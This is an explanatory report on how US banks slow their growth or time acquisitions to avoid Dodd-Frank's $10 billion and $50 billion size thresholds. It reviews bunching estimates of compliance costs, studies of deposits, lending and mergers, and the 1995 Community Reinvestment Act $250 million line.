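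A cost figure is much more useful if the source gives a date and makes clear whether the amount is annual or one-off, and before or after tax. The date is especially important for the $10 billion line, because an estimate from before 2018 may include a stress test that banks of that size no longer run. The figure should include only spending the bank would have avoided by staying below the line.

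A bank's accounts, by contrast, can make the cost of crossing a threshold look too small, because they don't list it separately. The salary of a lender who spends a day a week preparing for examiners appears with all the other salaries, and income the bank never earned, such as the interest on loans it replaced with government bonds, doesn't appear as an expense at all. If a bank spends heavily on preparation in the two years before it crosses, a comparison of its expenses just before and just after will also show only a small increase.

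Liberty Street Economics concluded that the total cost of crossing $10 billion was hard to work out but surely "nontrivial". Economists have since tried to infer the cost from the sizes banks chose, rather than from company claims or company accounts.

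## Detecting avoidance from the distribution of bank sizes

A bank that keeps its assets at $9.9 billion gives up the profit it would have made by growing. If it does so to avoid a rule, the rule presumably costs it more than that lost profit. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what something costs people from what they do to avoid it rather than from what they say about it.

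In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) measured how many more banks than expected were just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion, then calculated how much the duties at each threshold would have to cost to explain the excess. They estimated that the $10 billion duties cost 0.41% of a bank's yearly profit and that the $50 billion duties added another 0.11%.

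For a bank with $10 billion in assets, 0.41% of profit is only about $0.66 million a year. The rough budgets in the previous section were $3.7 million for a business lender and $13.7 million for a retail bank. The study is strong evidence that banks avoided crossing the thresholds, but its dollar figures are probably too low.

The study appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies*. Its published abstract describes the costs as substantial but much lower than banks' own estimates, and gives no numbers. The figures here come from the January 2022 working paper, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022). A June 2021 version, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), has the same main estimates. Columbia Business School's announcement of the research, *Avoiding a Future Bank Collapse* (2023), repeats the combined cost of 0.52% of profit for a $50 billion bank.

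### Counting banks near the line

The first step is to count the banks on each side of the $10 billion threshold. Alvero and colleagues used about 39,000 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2019 for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, and treated each holding company as one bank. For every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion before the Act and 0.42 after it.

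A shortage of banks just above $10 billion could have causes other than avoidance, such as managers liking round numbers. So the researchers made the same count at other round asset sizes, where no new duties began.

| Size | Banks just above per bank just below, before the Act | After the Act, until mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (a Dodd-Frank line) | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| $20 billion | 1.18 | 0.90 |
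| $30 billion | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| $40 billion | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| $50 billion (a Dodd-Frank line) | 0.71 | 0.46 |

"Just above" and "just below" mean within $1 billion for the first three sizes and within $2 billion for the other two. The ratio also fell at $20 billion and $30 billion, probably because there are so few banks of those sizes that a handful can change it. But the drop at $10 billion is much bigger than the others. The drop at $50 billion is less striking, since banks just above that size were already scarce before the Act.

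### Estimating the sizes expected without a line

A before-and-after count shows a change, but some of it could come from the banking industry's growth and consolidation over these years. To measure the excess of banks just below the thresholds, the researchers needed to estimate how many banks of each size there would have been in the same years without the thresholds.

They assumed that bank sizes would follow a power law, in which the number of banks falls by the same proportion each time size doubles. By their estimate, a $1 billion range of sizes around $20 billion would hold a little under half as many banks as an equally wide range around $10 billion. A range around $40 billion would hold a little under half as many as the one around $20 billion.

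If banks of every size grow at similar percentage rates, with some random variation each year, and new banks keep entering while others close or merge, the distribution of bank sizes eventually comes close to a power law. Bank sizes before the Act fit a power law well.

For the $10 billion threshold, the researchers fitted the curve to banks with assets between $3 billion and $40 billion. Most of these banks are too far from the threshold to have any reason to avoid it, so they show what the smooth pattern looks like. The choice of curve doesn't seem to matter much. With a log-normal distribution, another common description of firm sizes, the estimated costs were 0.34% of profit at $10 billion and 0.12% at $50 billion.

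### Measuring the excess

Suppose the smooth curve predicts ten banks between $9 billion and $10 billion, nine between $10 billion and $11 billion, and eight between $11 billion and $12 billion. The actual counts are 19, zero and eight. The nine extra banks below $10 billion match the nine missing just above it, so it looks as if every bank that would otherwise have been between $10 billion and $11 billion shrank to below $10 billion, and no larger bank did.

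A bank with a natural size of $11 billion is then the marginal bank, for which shrinking to $10 billion and paying for the new duties are equally profitable. A smaller bank prefers to shrink because it has less business to give up, while a larger one would lose too much and prefers to pay.

Real counts are less neat than this because depositors move money in and out, so a bank can't hold its assets at an exact figure, and because the measure of size differs between duties. The researchers therefore added a noise term, a random percentage difference between the size a bank aims for and the size it reports. They estimated it at about 4% for banks near $10 billion, so a bank aiming for exactly $10 billion would report between $9.6 billion and $10.4 billion about two-thirds of the time.

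A higher cost of crossing the threshold increases the excess of banks near it, and more noise spreads that excess out. The researchers used maximum likelihood to find the combination of cost, noise and curve that made the observed bank sizes most probable.

The noise in the model is as likely to push a bank's size up as down, so about half of the banks avoiding the threshold appear slightly above it. A bank that wants to avoid a duty would leave itself a safety margin. This may partly explain why the fitted model has 0.56 banks just above $10 billion for each one just below, when the actual figure was 0.42.

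### From the marginal bank to a cost

Estimating a cost from the marginal bank's size requires knowing how much profit the bank would lose by shrinking. In the model, a bank lends at a fixed interest rate but pays a higher rate on deposits as it grows. Its profit is its assets multiplied by its margin, the difference between the two rates. Growth adds assets but lowers the margin on all of them. At the bank's natural size the two effects cancel out, because 1% more assets would reduce the margin by 1% of its value.

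Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the marginal bank's natural size divided by the line. If the bank shrinks to the line, its assets are multiplied by e^(−x). Its margin rises, because it can turn away the most expensive deposits, and is multiplied by (1 + x). The share of its original profit that it keeps is therefore:

(1 + x) × e^(−x)

If the bank stays at its natural size and pays for the duties, it keeps 1 minus the cost, where the cost is a share of profit. The marginal bank does equally well either way, so the two amounts are equal:

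1 − cost = (1 + x)e^(−x)

cost = 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)

The formula no longer includes interest rates, so the size of the marginal bank alone determines the cost as a percentage of profit. The cost in dollars also depends on a bank's profit.

For an $11 billion marginal bank at the $10 billion line, *x* is the logarithm of 1.1, or 0.0953. The bank would keep 1.0953 × 0.9091 = 99.57% of its profit by shrinking, so the duties cost about 0.43% of profit. The researchers estimated that the marginal bank was slightly smaller, at $10.97 billion, which gives their figure of 0.41%. At the $50 billion line, they estimated $52.4 billion, which gives 0.11%.

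A bank might give up a billion dollars of assets to avoid so small a cost because those assets add little profit. Profits in the sample averaged 1.6% of assets, so an $11 billion bank would earn about $176 million a year. If it shrank to $10 billion, its margin would rise to about 1.75% and it would earn $175.3 million. It would lose 9% of its assets but only $0.75 million in profit, because it would no longer have to pay more on all its deposits to attract the last billion.

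Profit changes little near a bank's natural size, and the loss from shrinking grows roughly with the square of the distance from that size. A bank with a natural size of $10.1 billion would lose only about $8,000 a year by stopping at $10 billion, so almost any new duty would be enough to keep it there. The table applies the formula to other marginal banks at the $10 billion threshold.

| Natural size of the marginal bank | Cost as a share of profit | Yearly cost for a $10 billion bank |
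|---|---|---|
| $10.1 billion | 0.005% | $8,000 |
| $10.5 billion | 0.12% | $0.2 million |
| $11 billion | 0.43% | $0.7 million |
| $12 billion | 1.5% | $2.4 million |
| $14.3 billion | 5% | $8 million |
| $17 billion | 10% | $16 million |

If crossing the $10 billion threshold cost banks 5% of profit, and they could adjust their size freely, there would be a shortage of banks between $10 billion and about $14.3 billion. The shortage in the data was much smaller.

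### The estimates and how firm they are

A $50 billion bank is subject to both sets of duties, so its total cost in the model is 0.52% of profit, or $4.16 million a year. That would pay 52 compliance officers $80,000 each.

The researchers also ran their procedure where no Dodd-Frank threshold applied, at $10 billion and $50 billion before the Act and at $20 billion and $40 billion after it. The estimated costs were all below 0.03% of profit, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results make it hard to explain the excess at $10 billion by anything except the Dodd-Frank duties.

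The evidence at $50 billion is weaker. The 95% confidence interval there is about 0.02% to 0.2% of profit, compared with about 0.28% to 0.53% at $10 billion. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each quarterly report as independent, so a bank that stays at $9.8 billion for three years counts 12 times. The number of banks is also small. One comparison used 559 reports over eight years from banks with between about $8.6 billion and $11.4 billion in assets, or around 17 banks at a time.

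The 2018 Act provided another test, because it removed the company-run stress test at $10 billion and most of the duties at $50 billion. If banks had bunched to avoid these duties, they should have had less reason to afterwards. The estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion, to 0.22% of profit, and almost to zero at $50 billion. Some bunching at $10 billion was to be expected, since the debit fee cap still applied there.

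The direction of these changes is reassuring, but Alvero and colleagues had little more than a year of data after the change and had to keep the noise and the shape of the curve at their earlier values. The drop at $10 billion could be due to chance. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, a 2026 Cleveland Fed commentary, also found less bunching below $50 billion, using data up to 2023.

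The researchers also simulated an economy with and without the Dodd-Frank thresholds. In the simulation, the thresholds reduced total bank lending by 0.065% and the output of businesses that borrow from banks by 0.02%. Big banks' share of all assets rose very slightly because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer new banks opened.

These effects are tiny, but the simulation starts from the low cost estimates, so it would understate the damage if those are too low. It also treats all borrowers as one typical business. A firm that depends on a bank keeping its assets at $9.9 billion could have real trouble getting a loan without visibly affecting the total.

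### Do banks overstate their costs?

The researchers compared their result with several other estimates of what Dodd-Frank cost banks. The highest, from a *Bank Director* magazine survey, was 9.9% of profit. Columbia Business School used the gap between this figure and 0.52% to argue that banks exaggerate.

They probably do, but this comparison is weak evidence of it. The 9.9% figure comes from a survey of only ten banks. The other numerical estimates in the working paper range from 0.9% to 1.8%, roughly two to three and a half times the bunching figure. The 1.8% estimate, by the American Action Forum, a think tank, wasn't based on asking banks. The working paper lists its source as the Federal Register, the government's official journal of new rules.

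Banks' own estimates of what the Act cost them can also include the cost of rules that apply to banks of every size. The bunching method leaves out that cost, because a bank can't avoid it by staying small. The two kinds of estimate could therefore differ a good deal even if every bank answered honestly.

The debit fee cap gives another reason, apart from the surveys, to doubt the low figure of $0.66 million. The cap costs a bank about 20 cents per purchase, so a bank would lose $0.66 million on 3.3 million purchases a year, or about 11,000 active cardholders making 300 purchases each. A $10 billion bank with an ordinary retail business would have many more cardholders than that. Even if it recovered three-quarters of the loss through higher account fees, its remaining loss would reach $0.66 million with 44,000 cardholders, before counting the cost of examiners or stress tests.

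So the model is probably missing something.

### Banks that cannot adjust, or only delay

The model assumes that every bank near the threshold faces the same cost as a share of profit and is free to shrink. But a business lender with few debit cards may have little reason to stay below $10 billion, and a bank that has promised its shareholders growth may feel unable to stop growing. If only some banks respond, they must come from further above the threshold to produce the same excess of banks just below it, so the cost to them must be higher than the model implies.

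If half the banks ignore the threshold, for example, the other half must include banks that would otherwise have had up to about $12 billion in assets. That implies a cost of 1.5% of profit for the banks that respond. If only a little over a quarter respond, the largest of them would otherwise have had about $14.3 billion, and the implied cost is 5% of profit.

It is hard to tell from bank sizes alone how many banks respond to the threshold. The researchers treat the banks still found just above $10 billion as the result of noise, but some may be there because they couldn't or didn't want to shrink. Following individual banks over time could help separate the two groups. Banks that crossed $10 billion by accident should soon drop back below it, while those that chose to cross should stay above it and keep growing.

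Other banks may only be delaying their move past $10 billion. Banks in the sample grew by an average of 7.7% a year, so a typical bank would take about 15 months to grow from $10 billion to $11 billion. The excess of banks below the threshold could therefore consist largely of banks that paused for a year or so before crossing it.

The formula still works for a pause if the costs recur every year, because each year the bank compares the cost of that year's duties with that year's lost profit. But the method largely misses one-off costs. A bank that puts off buying a new computer system saves only the interest on the money in the meantime. At a 7% interest rate, the $0.66 million a year could be what a bank saves by postponing a single bill of about $9.4 million. The method doesn't count money the bank has already spent on preparing.

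Alvero and colleagues checked whether banks had been slow to react to the Act. They left out the first one, two and three years of data after it passed, and the estimated regulatory cost at the $10 billion threshold stayed between 0.43% and 0.46% of profit. That makes a slow reaction unlikely, but the test doesn't account for banks that never respond or for one-off costs.

### The assumption that profit is flat

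The dollar figure probably depends most on the assumption that profit is nearly flat around a bank's natural size. If the marginal bank's last billion in assets would have earned the average 1.6% instead of almost nothing, giving it up would cost $16 million a year, or about 9% of the bank's profit. The same excess of banks below the threshold would then imply a cost more than 20 times as high.

The flat curve is reasonable for a bank that has already reached its best size. But many banks near $10 billion are still growing because they haven't yet had time to make all the profitable loans they could. Stopping would cost such a bank much more than the formula implies, so its decision to stop would be a sign that the duties are expensive.

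The formula is exact only if the cost of deposits rises linearly with the logarithm of size. Before the Act, profit margins averaged 2.3% at banks with about $10 billion in assets and 2.1% at banks with about $11 billion. This difference implies that the formula's error is 0.039 percentage points, about a tenth of the estimate.

That looks like a mistake. The calculation needs the change in margin per unit of *x*, but the researchers used the whole 0.2-point drop, which happened over a distance of only 0.095. Dividing by that distance makes the change about ten times as large and raises the error to about 0.4 percentage points, as big as the estimate itself. Correcting for this error would bring the estimated cost down to roughly zero, which is hard to believe given the debit fee cap. The averages come from different banks and are probably noisy, so they shouldn't be taken as a better estimate,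 but they show how strongly the result depends on the shape of the profit curve, which can't be inferred from bank sizes.

The cost of crossing $10 billion is therefore uncertain. It is probably several times 0.41% of profit for a bank with many debit cards, and could be close to 0.41% for a bank with few. The excess of banks just below the threshold is much better established, and it is enough for a regulator to tell whether banks are avoiding a threshold.

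### Why comparing banks on either side misleads

A simpler approach is to compare the expenses of banks above and below the threshold. Alvero and colleagues tried two common versions of this comparison and found almost no effect.

The first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. The researchers took banks with between $3 billion and $40 billion in assets in mid-2010 and treated those above $10 billion as affected. They compared the two groups' spending from 2003 to 2018 on staff, lawyers, data processing, auditing and similar items, relative to assets. No category of spending rose significantly more at the larger banks, and their spending on communications fell.

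The second method, regression discontinuity, compares firms just above a threshold with firms just below it. Firms that close in size should be similar, so a sudden difference at the threshold can be attributed to the rule. Banks just above $10 billion in assets had slightly higher auditing costs and slightly lower communications costs than banks just below, but the other cost items showed no clear difference.

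Regression discontinuity works only if firms can't choose which side of the threshold they are on. Suppose the retail banks from the previous section all stop at $9.9 billion, while the business lenders keep growing. The only banks above the threshold are then the business lenders, for which crossing costs less. A researcher who measured their costs perfectly would find $3.7 million a year and miss the retail banks' $13.7 million.

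Difference-in-differences has a related problem, even though it sorts banks by their size before the rule. A $9.5 billion bank that stops growing and hires staff to prepare for crossing the threshold counts as unaffected. An $11 billion bank that shrinks to escape the requirements counts as affected, although it no longer bears their cost. Both errors make the measured difference between the groups too small. When applied to expenses, neither method captures the fees a bank can no longer collect.

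The comparisons were also too imprecise to detect a cost as small as the one implied by bunching, which was 0.41% of profit. For a $10 billion bank, that is about $0.66 million, or less than 0.007% of assets. The standard error (the typical chance error) of the difference-in-differences estimate was 0.018% of assets for total administrative expenses and 0.081% for salaries. Even if no bank had avoided the threshold, the test would very likely have missed an increase that small, so finding none is not evidence that the duties cost little.

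Avoidance causes the same difficulty for research on other size-based rules. Earlier studies of disclosure rules had to concentrate on the few cases in which companies couldn't manipulate their size, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021). The full study, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), used the manipulation as evidence instead. It found companies bunching below several thresholds for US disclosure and governance rules, which apply according to the value of the shares held by outside investors. It estimated the total cost of the rules at 4.1% of the median public company's market value, so studies of bunching don't always find small costs.

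## How banks slowed their growth below $10 billion

The excess of banks just under $10 billion shows that banks avoided crossing the threshold. Several researchers have followed banks over time to learn how they did it, how long they stayed below it and whether their borrowers suffered. Most banks that slowed their growth seem to have delayed crossing rather than given up on it. They took in fewer deposits for a while, and many then crossed by buying another bank. Researchers disagree about whether these banks also lent less.

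### How often banks crossed

In a 2016 post for Liberty Street Economics, the economists Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang looked at quarterly reports from banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, over roughly five years on each side of the Dodd-Frank Act. The share of reports showing less than $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% after it, an increase that was statistically significant at the 99% confidence level. Morgan and Yang found no similar shift in the ranges from $7 billion to $9 billion or from $11 billion to $13 billion, so the cause was probably something specific to $10 billion.

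Banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets crossed the $10 billion threshold less often after the Act. Before the Act, 25 of the 167 reports from banks in this range (15%) were followed by four straight quarters above $10 billion. After the Act, 16 of 217 were (7%).

Before the Act, banks made one lasting crossing of the $10 billion threshold for every 6.7 quarters they spent between $9 billion and $10 billion, compared with one for every 13.6 quarters afterwards. If banks left that range only by crossing, they spent an average of about 20 months there before the Act and about 41 months after it, which suggests a rough delay of 21 months. The average before the Act is close to ordinary growth, since a bank growing by 7.7% a year, the average rate in the bunching study, takes about 17 months to get from $9 billion to $10 billion.

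That is probably too long, because some banks shrank, sold themselves or were still below $10 billion when the data ended, which adds quarters to the count but no crossings. A weak economy could also have slowed the growth of banks of every size after 2010. Morgan and Yang gave crossing rates only for $10 billion, so the fall in that rate can't be compared with the change at another size, such as $8 billion, to estimate how much of it was unrelated to the Act.

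### Fewer deposits and fewer securities

*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how banks slowed their growth. It compares 2003–2008 with 2011–2016, omitting the two years around the Act's passage. After the Act, deposit growth slowed at banks with $8 billion to $10 billion in assets relative to banks that were somewhat smaller ($6 billion to $8 billion) or larger ($10 billion to $15 billion).

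A bank's assets equal its debts plus its owners' capital, so it can't grow unless someone supplies the money, and depositors usually supply most of it. A bank that wants fewer deposits can pay a slightly lower interest rate and let the customers who care most about the rate go elsewhere. Ballew and colleagues found no sign that the banks below the threshold cut branches relative to the comparison group, which makes sense for banks that intend to start growing again.

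With less money coming in, the banks added fewer bonds and other securities. Securities are easy to cut back because a bank can stop buying them without turning away customers. First Midwest Bancorp, an Illinois company, had $9.1 billion in assets in September 2014 and about $9.5 billion after a small acquisition that December. Its chief executive, Michael Scudder, said the company had a lot of flexibility about when to cross $10 billion, and Banking Exchange reported that it had enough liquidity to move money from low-yielding securities into better-paying loans. A bank can keep doing this for some time, earning more from the same total assets, until it runs short of securities to sell.

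Ballew and colleagues found that banks' return on assets, meaning profit as a share of everything a bank owns, fell while the banks were trying to stay below the line. One would expect banks near the line to earn a higher return instead, and the bunching model predicts the same.

Early spending on staff and systems may explain part of the fall, because it lowers profit before a bank crosses $10 billion. The banks may also have given up business that would have earned more per dollar than their existing assets did on average. Either way, waiting below $10 billion cost them more than the bunching model allows for, which is another reason to think its estimate of 0.41% of profit is too low.

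### Crossing by buying another bank

Banks sped up again as they crossed the $10 billion threshold. Ballew and colleagues compared the time banks took to grow from $10 billion to $12 billion with the time they took to grow from $13 billion to $15 billion, where no new duties began. They also compared acquisitions by banks with between $9 billion and $12 billion in assets with those by smaller and larger banks. After the Act, banks near the threshold bought other banks more often, and they sped up mainly through these acquisitions. The researchers found that few banks had instead grown quickly by attracting new deposits.

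Nicoletti explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that a larger bank can spread the fixed costs over more assets, and an acquisition adds those assets all at once. The retail bank in the earlier example needed about $11.1 billion in assets to earn as much as it did with just under $10 billion. Growing at 7.7% a year, it would take about 17 months to reach that size from $10 billion. Buying a bank with $1.5 billion in assets would take it past that size immediately.

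The argument is stronger for examiners and stress tests than for debit card fees. When a bank above the $10 billion threshold buys a smaller one, the fee cap extends to the smaller bank's cards. The lost fees grow with the number of cardholders, so a target with many business loans and few debit cards would be a better buy.

The banks being bought were also larger and riskier than the targets of comparable buyers. Ballew and colleagues judged risk by how much a target's profits had varied over the previous three years, and by how much capital and profit it had to absorb such swings. In the policy brief *Bright Lines*, the same researchers (Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew) reported that the buyers also paid more. A bank in a hurry to reach a certain size has fewer suitable targets, so the threshold, though meant to make banking safer, may have led some banks to buy riskier targets or pay more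 as they crossed it.

Longer-run data also show how much acquisitions contributed to growth. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, followed banks that filed reports in every quarter from mid-2010 to the end of 2024. Of those that began with less than $10 billion in assets, 61 had crossed that threshold by the end, and four of them had passed $50 billion. The table gives the growth rate of the median bank in each group. For the last column, Marsh and Jacobs removed the effect of mergers by comparing a merged bank's assets with the combined assets of both banks before the merger.

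| Banks below $10 billion in mid-2010 | Growth per year | Growth per year without mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed $50 billion (4 banks) | 17% | 7% |
| Passed $10 billion but not $50 billion (57 banks) | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Stayed below $10 billion | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Without mergers, the 57 banks grew hardly any faster than the banks that stayed small. A bank that started with $5 billion in assets and grew by 4.6% a year would have had about $9.6 billion at the end of 2024, just under the $10 billion threshold. At 9.9% a year, it would have had almost $20 billion.

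Marsh and Jacobs conclude that some banks near the line slow down to avoid it, while others grow quickly to spread the cost. Their data only modestly support this. Because 95% of US banks have $6 billion or less, most of the banks that stayed below $10 billion were never close to it, and their slow growth is weak evidence of avoidance. Mergers were also an important source of growth for banks that already had more than $10 billion in 2010, which suggests that many of the 61 would have bought other banks even without the threshold.

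Comparing only the start and end of a 14-year period also hides any changes in growth rate in between. Ballew and colleagues' results suggest that the same bank can slow its growth at one stage and speed it up at another.

### Few banks stopped for good

Ballew and colleagues counted 93 banks that had grown to at least $8 billion in assets at some point before 2015. Only three of them were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. The researchers take this as evidence that very few banks chose to stay under the threshold permanently.

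The count is good evidence that banks did not avoid the threshold permanently, but it doesn't show that 90 banks waited and then crossed. Some may have passed $10 billion before the Act, and others may have grown past it later without slowing down. Banking Exchange reported that many executives were thinking more about the advantages of being a larger regional bank than about the new rules. A bank that sold itself to a bigger one would also no longer be below $10 billion, even though it had never crossed on its own.

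Few banks stayed below $10 billion permanently, which suggests that the excess just under the threshold consists mostly of banks that had paused their growth. Morgan and Yang found 217 reports of assets between $9 billion and $10 billion after the Act, but these came from only about ten banks at a time, so a few banks pausing at any moment are enough to produce the excess.

Most growing banks eventually take on the duties, so avoidance does less harm than the excess of banks below the threshold suggests. The threshold also does little to limit bank size, because banks can wait two years and then buy a large competitor. Morgan and Yang raised the possibility that slower growth is a benefit of such thresholds, since very large banks can endanger the financial system. They quoted Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on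 size. But they noted that nobody considers a $10 billion bank dangerous to the system, so the argument applies only to higher thresholds.

### Comparing each bank with itself

Ballew and colleagues' main estimates compare banks of different sizes, so lasting differences between the banks could affect the results. For example, the banks near $10 billion after 2010 might have been in slow-growing cities. Researchers often add bank fixed effects to remove everything about a bank that stays the same over the study. The estimate then depends on how each bank's growth changed as it moved towards or away from $10 billion.

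When Ballew and colleagues added bank fixed effects, their estimates stayed about the same size but became much less precise. They were no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

The researchers reply that fixed effects don't suit their question. Some of their banks appear only before the Act or only after it, so they add nothing to a comparison of the same bank across the two periods. The researchers also wanted to compare banks of different sizes and let each bank move in and out of the group near the threshold as it grew. Fixed effects discard most of that information.

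The estimates did not shrink towards zero when the researchers removed lasting differences between banks, which suggests that those differences did not produce the result. But there are few banks near $10 billion, and this stricter test was too imprecise to confirm the finding. The evidence for the slowdown itself is still fairly strong, because Morgan and Yang found it with a different method and Alvero and colleagues found bunching consistent with it. The details that only Ballew and colleagues measured, such as the fall in securities growth, are less certain.

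### Did the banks lend less?

When a bank slowed its growth to stay below $10 billion, the effect on borrowers depended on whether it cut back on bonds or loans. If it made fewer loans, some businesses may have had to pay more for credit or go without it. Other investors bought the government bonds it passed up, probably with little noticeable effect.

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below the thresholds increased their total loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, also grew more slowly. Government bonds count for little or nothing in that total, so cutting back only on those bonds would have changed it little. An event study, a method that usually measures how share prices react to news, implied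 that banks above the thresholds would bear higher net costs from the Act.

Ballew and colleagues looked for the same effects and didn't find them. Loan growth at banks with $8 billion to $10 billion in assets did not slow relative to their comparison group. Balance-sheet totals can hide changes in new lending, so they also checked the small-business loans that banks report under the Community Reinvestment Act, and again found no difference. They found no increase in interest rates, measured by the income banks earned on their loans and the rates banks offered on small construction loans.

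Ballew and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement, one of which is the choice of comparison group. They report that Bouwman's team found that loans at banks with $7 billion to $10 billion in assets grew more slowly than at smaller banks but faster than at larger ones. Ballew's study puts smaller and larger banks in the same comparison group, so these differences could cancel out on average.

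The other explanation is the type of loan. Bouwman and colleagues measured interest rates on syndicated loans, which several banks make together, usually to a large company. Ballew and colleagues object that the biggest banks do most of this lending, so its rates may be a poor guide to what a bank with $9 billion in assets charges a local business.

Both teams could be right about the loans they studied. A bank that wants to grow more slowly can turn down a share in a syndicated loan without losing a local customer, so that may be the first lending it gives up. The failure to find an effect on small-business loans is limited evidence that there was none, because Ballew's sample was too small to confirm the slowdown in deposits under the stricter test and could easily miss a modest slowdown in lending. Interest income also responds slowly to changes in lending, since most of it comes from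 loans made in earlier years. Banks probably cut back on securities more than on loans, but the evidence doesn't rule out some harm to borrowers.

### Small-business loans above the line

*Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit* (Dhasmana, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, adds evidence on loan pricing, but mostly for banks that had crossed $10 billion. Dhasmana studied small-business loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, which covers part of the loss if the borrower defaults. The guarantee averaged 64% of the loan in this sample.

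The main estimate uses about 41,000 loans from banks with roughly $6 billion to $16.5 billion in assets. Dhasmana measured the jump in interest rates at the $10 billion threshold in 2006–2009 and again from 2012 on, then took the difference between the two jumps. This removes any gap between larger and smaller banks that existed before the Act.

By this measure, loans from banks just above the line became 0.86 percentage points more expensive relative to loans from banks just below it. The estimate was 0.5 points when Dhasmana excluded banks within about 5% of the line, which were the most likely to have adjusted their size. On a typical loan of about $90,000, these increases would cost the borrower $450 to $770 in the first year. The average loan in the sample cost 2.83 points more than the prime rate, the standard rate that banks charge good customers. Before the Act, the larger banks had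 charged about 0.4 points less than the smaller ones, so about half of the 0.86 points reflects the end of that discount, though the earlier difference was not statistically significant.

The share of each loan that the government guaranteed also rose by about six percentage points at banks above the threshold, though this result is only marginally significant. Loans were slightly smaller and shorter, but chance could easily explain these differences.

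There are good reasons to doubt that the $10 billion duties caused the higher rates. Dhasmana repeated the calculation at $6 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion, where the Act added no duties, and found increases of 1.0, 0.77 and 0.78 points. These are about as large as the increase at $10 billion, though none is statistically significant, which Dhasmana takes as support for the main result. The largest increase came from the $6 billion test, which used only banks below $9.9 billion, so none of them could have crossed the $10 billion threshold. Larger banks in general may have raised their rates relative to smaller ones.

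Avoidance is also a problem here, because the banks that cross $10 billion may differ from those that stay below it. Subtracting the earlier jump can't correct for this, since banks began avoiding the threshold only after the Act.

The paper's text and table also conflict on which banks raised their rates more. The text says the effect was stronger at banks that lend heavily to businesses, but the table shows an increase of 0.86 points at banks that do little business lending and 0.2 points at banks that do a lot. One of the two must be wrong, so neither is much use as evidence of how the duties affect lending.

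The paper doesn't show whether banks waiting below the $10 billion threshold cut their lending, because it mainly compares them with banks above it. But if the banks above it did raise their rates, that would matter for the earlier dispute, because Ballew's comparison group included banks with $10 billion to $15 billion in assets. An increase on both sides of the threshold would have shown up as no difference.

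### An earlier line at $250 million

Clearer evidence of harm to borrowers comes from a much lower threshold. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend throughout the areas where they operate, including poorer neighbourhoods. A 1995 reform divided banks into small and large at $250 million in assets. Examiners assessed large banks about every two years on their lending, community investments and branch services. Small banks had a simpler test of lending alone, about every five years, and didn't have to disclose where they made small-business loans.

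A bank counted as small if it had less than $250 million in assets on 31 December of either of the two previous years, so it could keep the simpler test by falling below that amount every second December.

In *Strategically Staying Small*, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) found a clear excess of banks just below $250 million from 1996 to 2004. They estimated the excess at about 600 yearly reports, or 66 banks in a typical year, by comparing bank sizes with those before the reform. Fitting a smooth curve to the later sizes instead gave an estimate of about 410 reports. There was no visible excess at $150 million or $350 million, or at $250 million before the reform.

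The researchers tracked banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in assets in 1994, before the reform, to see how they stayed small. Compared with other banks, their yearly growth after inflation fell by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. This was a large change, since average growth in the sample was 5.6%. The drop came in 1995, with no sign of a slowdown in the years before. Unlike the $10 billion results, these estimates include bank fixed effects and are still statistically significant, because the study covered thousands of banks.

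These banks slowed their growth in loans as well as in cash and securities. Annual loan growth fell by 5.2 percentage points and annual growth in cash by 6.6 points. The banks also earned more interest per dollar lent and had slightly fewer bad loans, which suggests that they became choosier about borrowers. The slowdown was larger at banks that had been growing slowly before the reform. Cespedes and colleagues suggest these banks had fewer good lending opportunities to give up.

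After the reform, banks near the line rejected 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more of the mortgage applications from people with low or moderate incomes, or from poorer neighbourhoods, compared with other applications to the same banks. The researchers found no evidence that other banks made up the difference. Earlier studies generally found that the Community Reinvestment Act increased lending overall, but banks' efforts to stay below the 1995 line reduced it for some of the people the law was written to help.

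The study also found that the share of workplaces with fewer than 20 employees fell more in counties where banks near the $10 billion threshold had more of the branches. One standard deviation more of these branches was associated with an extra fall of about 0.06 percentage points, or two-thirds of the usual yearly decline, and with a fall of about 4% in patents by independent inventors. These results are less convincing than the ones for the banks themselves, because many other things affect a county's businesses and the patent result is only just statistically significant.

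Staying below $10 billion probably did less harm than in the 1995 case. A $225 million bank may be one of only a few lenders in a small town, and its main business is local loans. A $9 billion bank has more securities it can reduce before it cuts lending, and its customers are more likely to have another bank nearby. But that case shows that banks will cut lending to stay under a threshold, so banks near $10 billion may have cut loans as well as securities.

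In 2005 regulators extended a simpler examination to banks with between $250 million and $1 billion, so the full examination began at $1 billion. The excess at $250 million disappeared, and none appeared at $1 billion. Cespedes and colleagues suggest that banks near $1 billion had already paid for the systems and staff the full examination required, so they had little to gain by shrinking. Firms that haven't yet paid to comply may therefore do the most to avoid a new threshold.

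## Delayed mergers and crossing a line by acquisition

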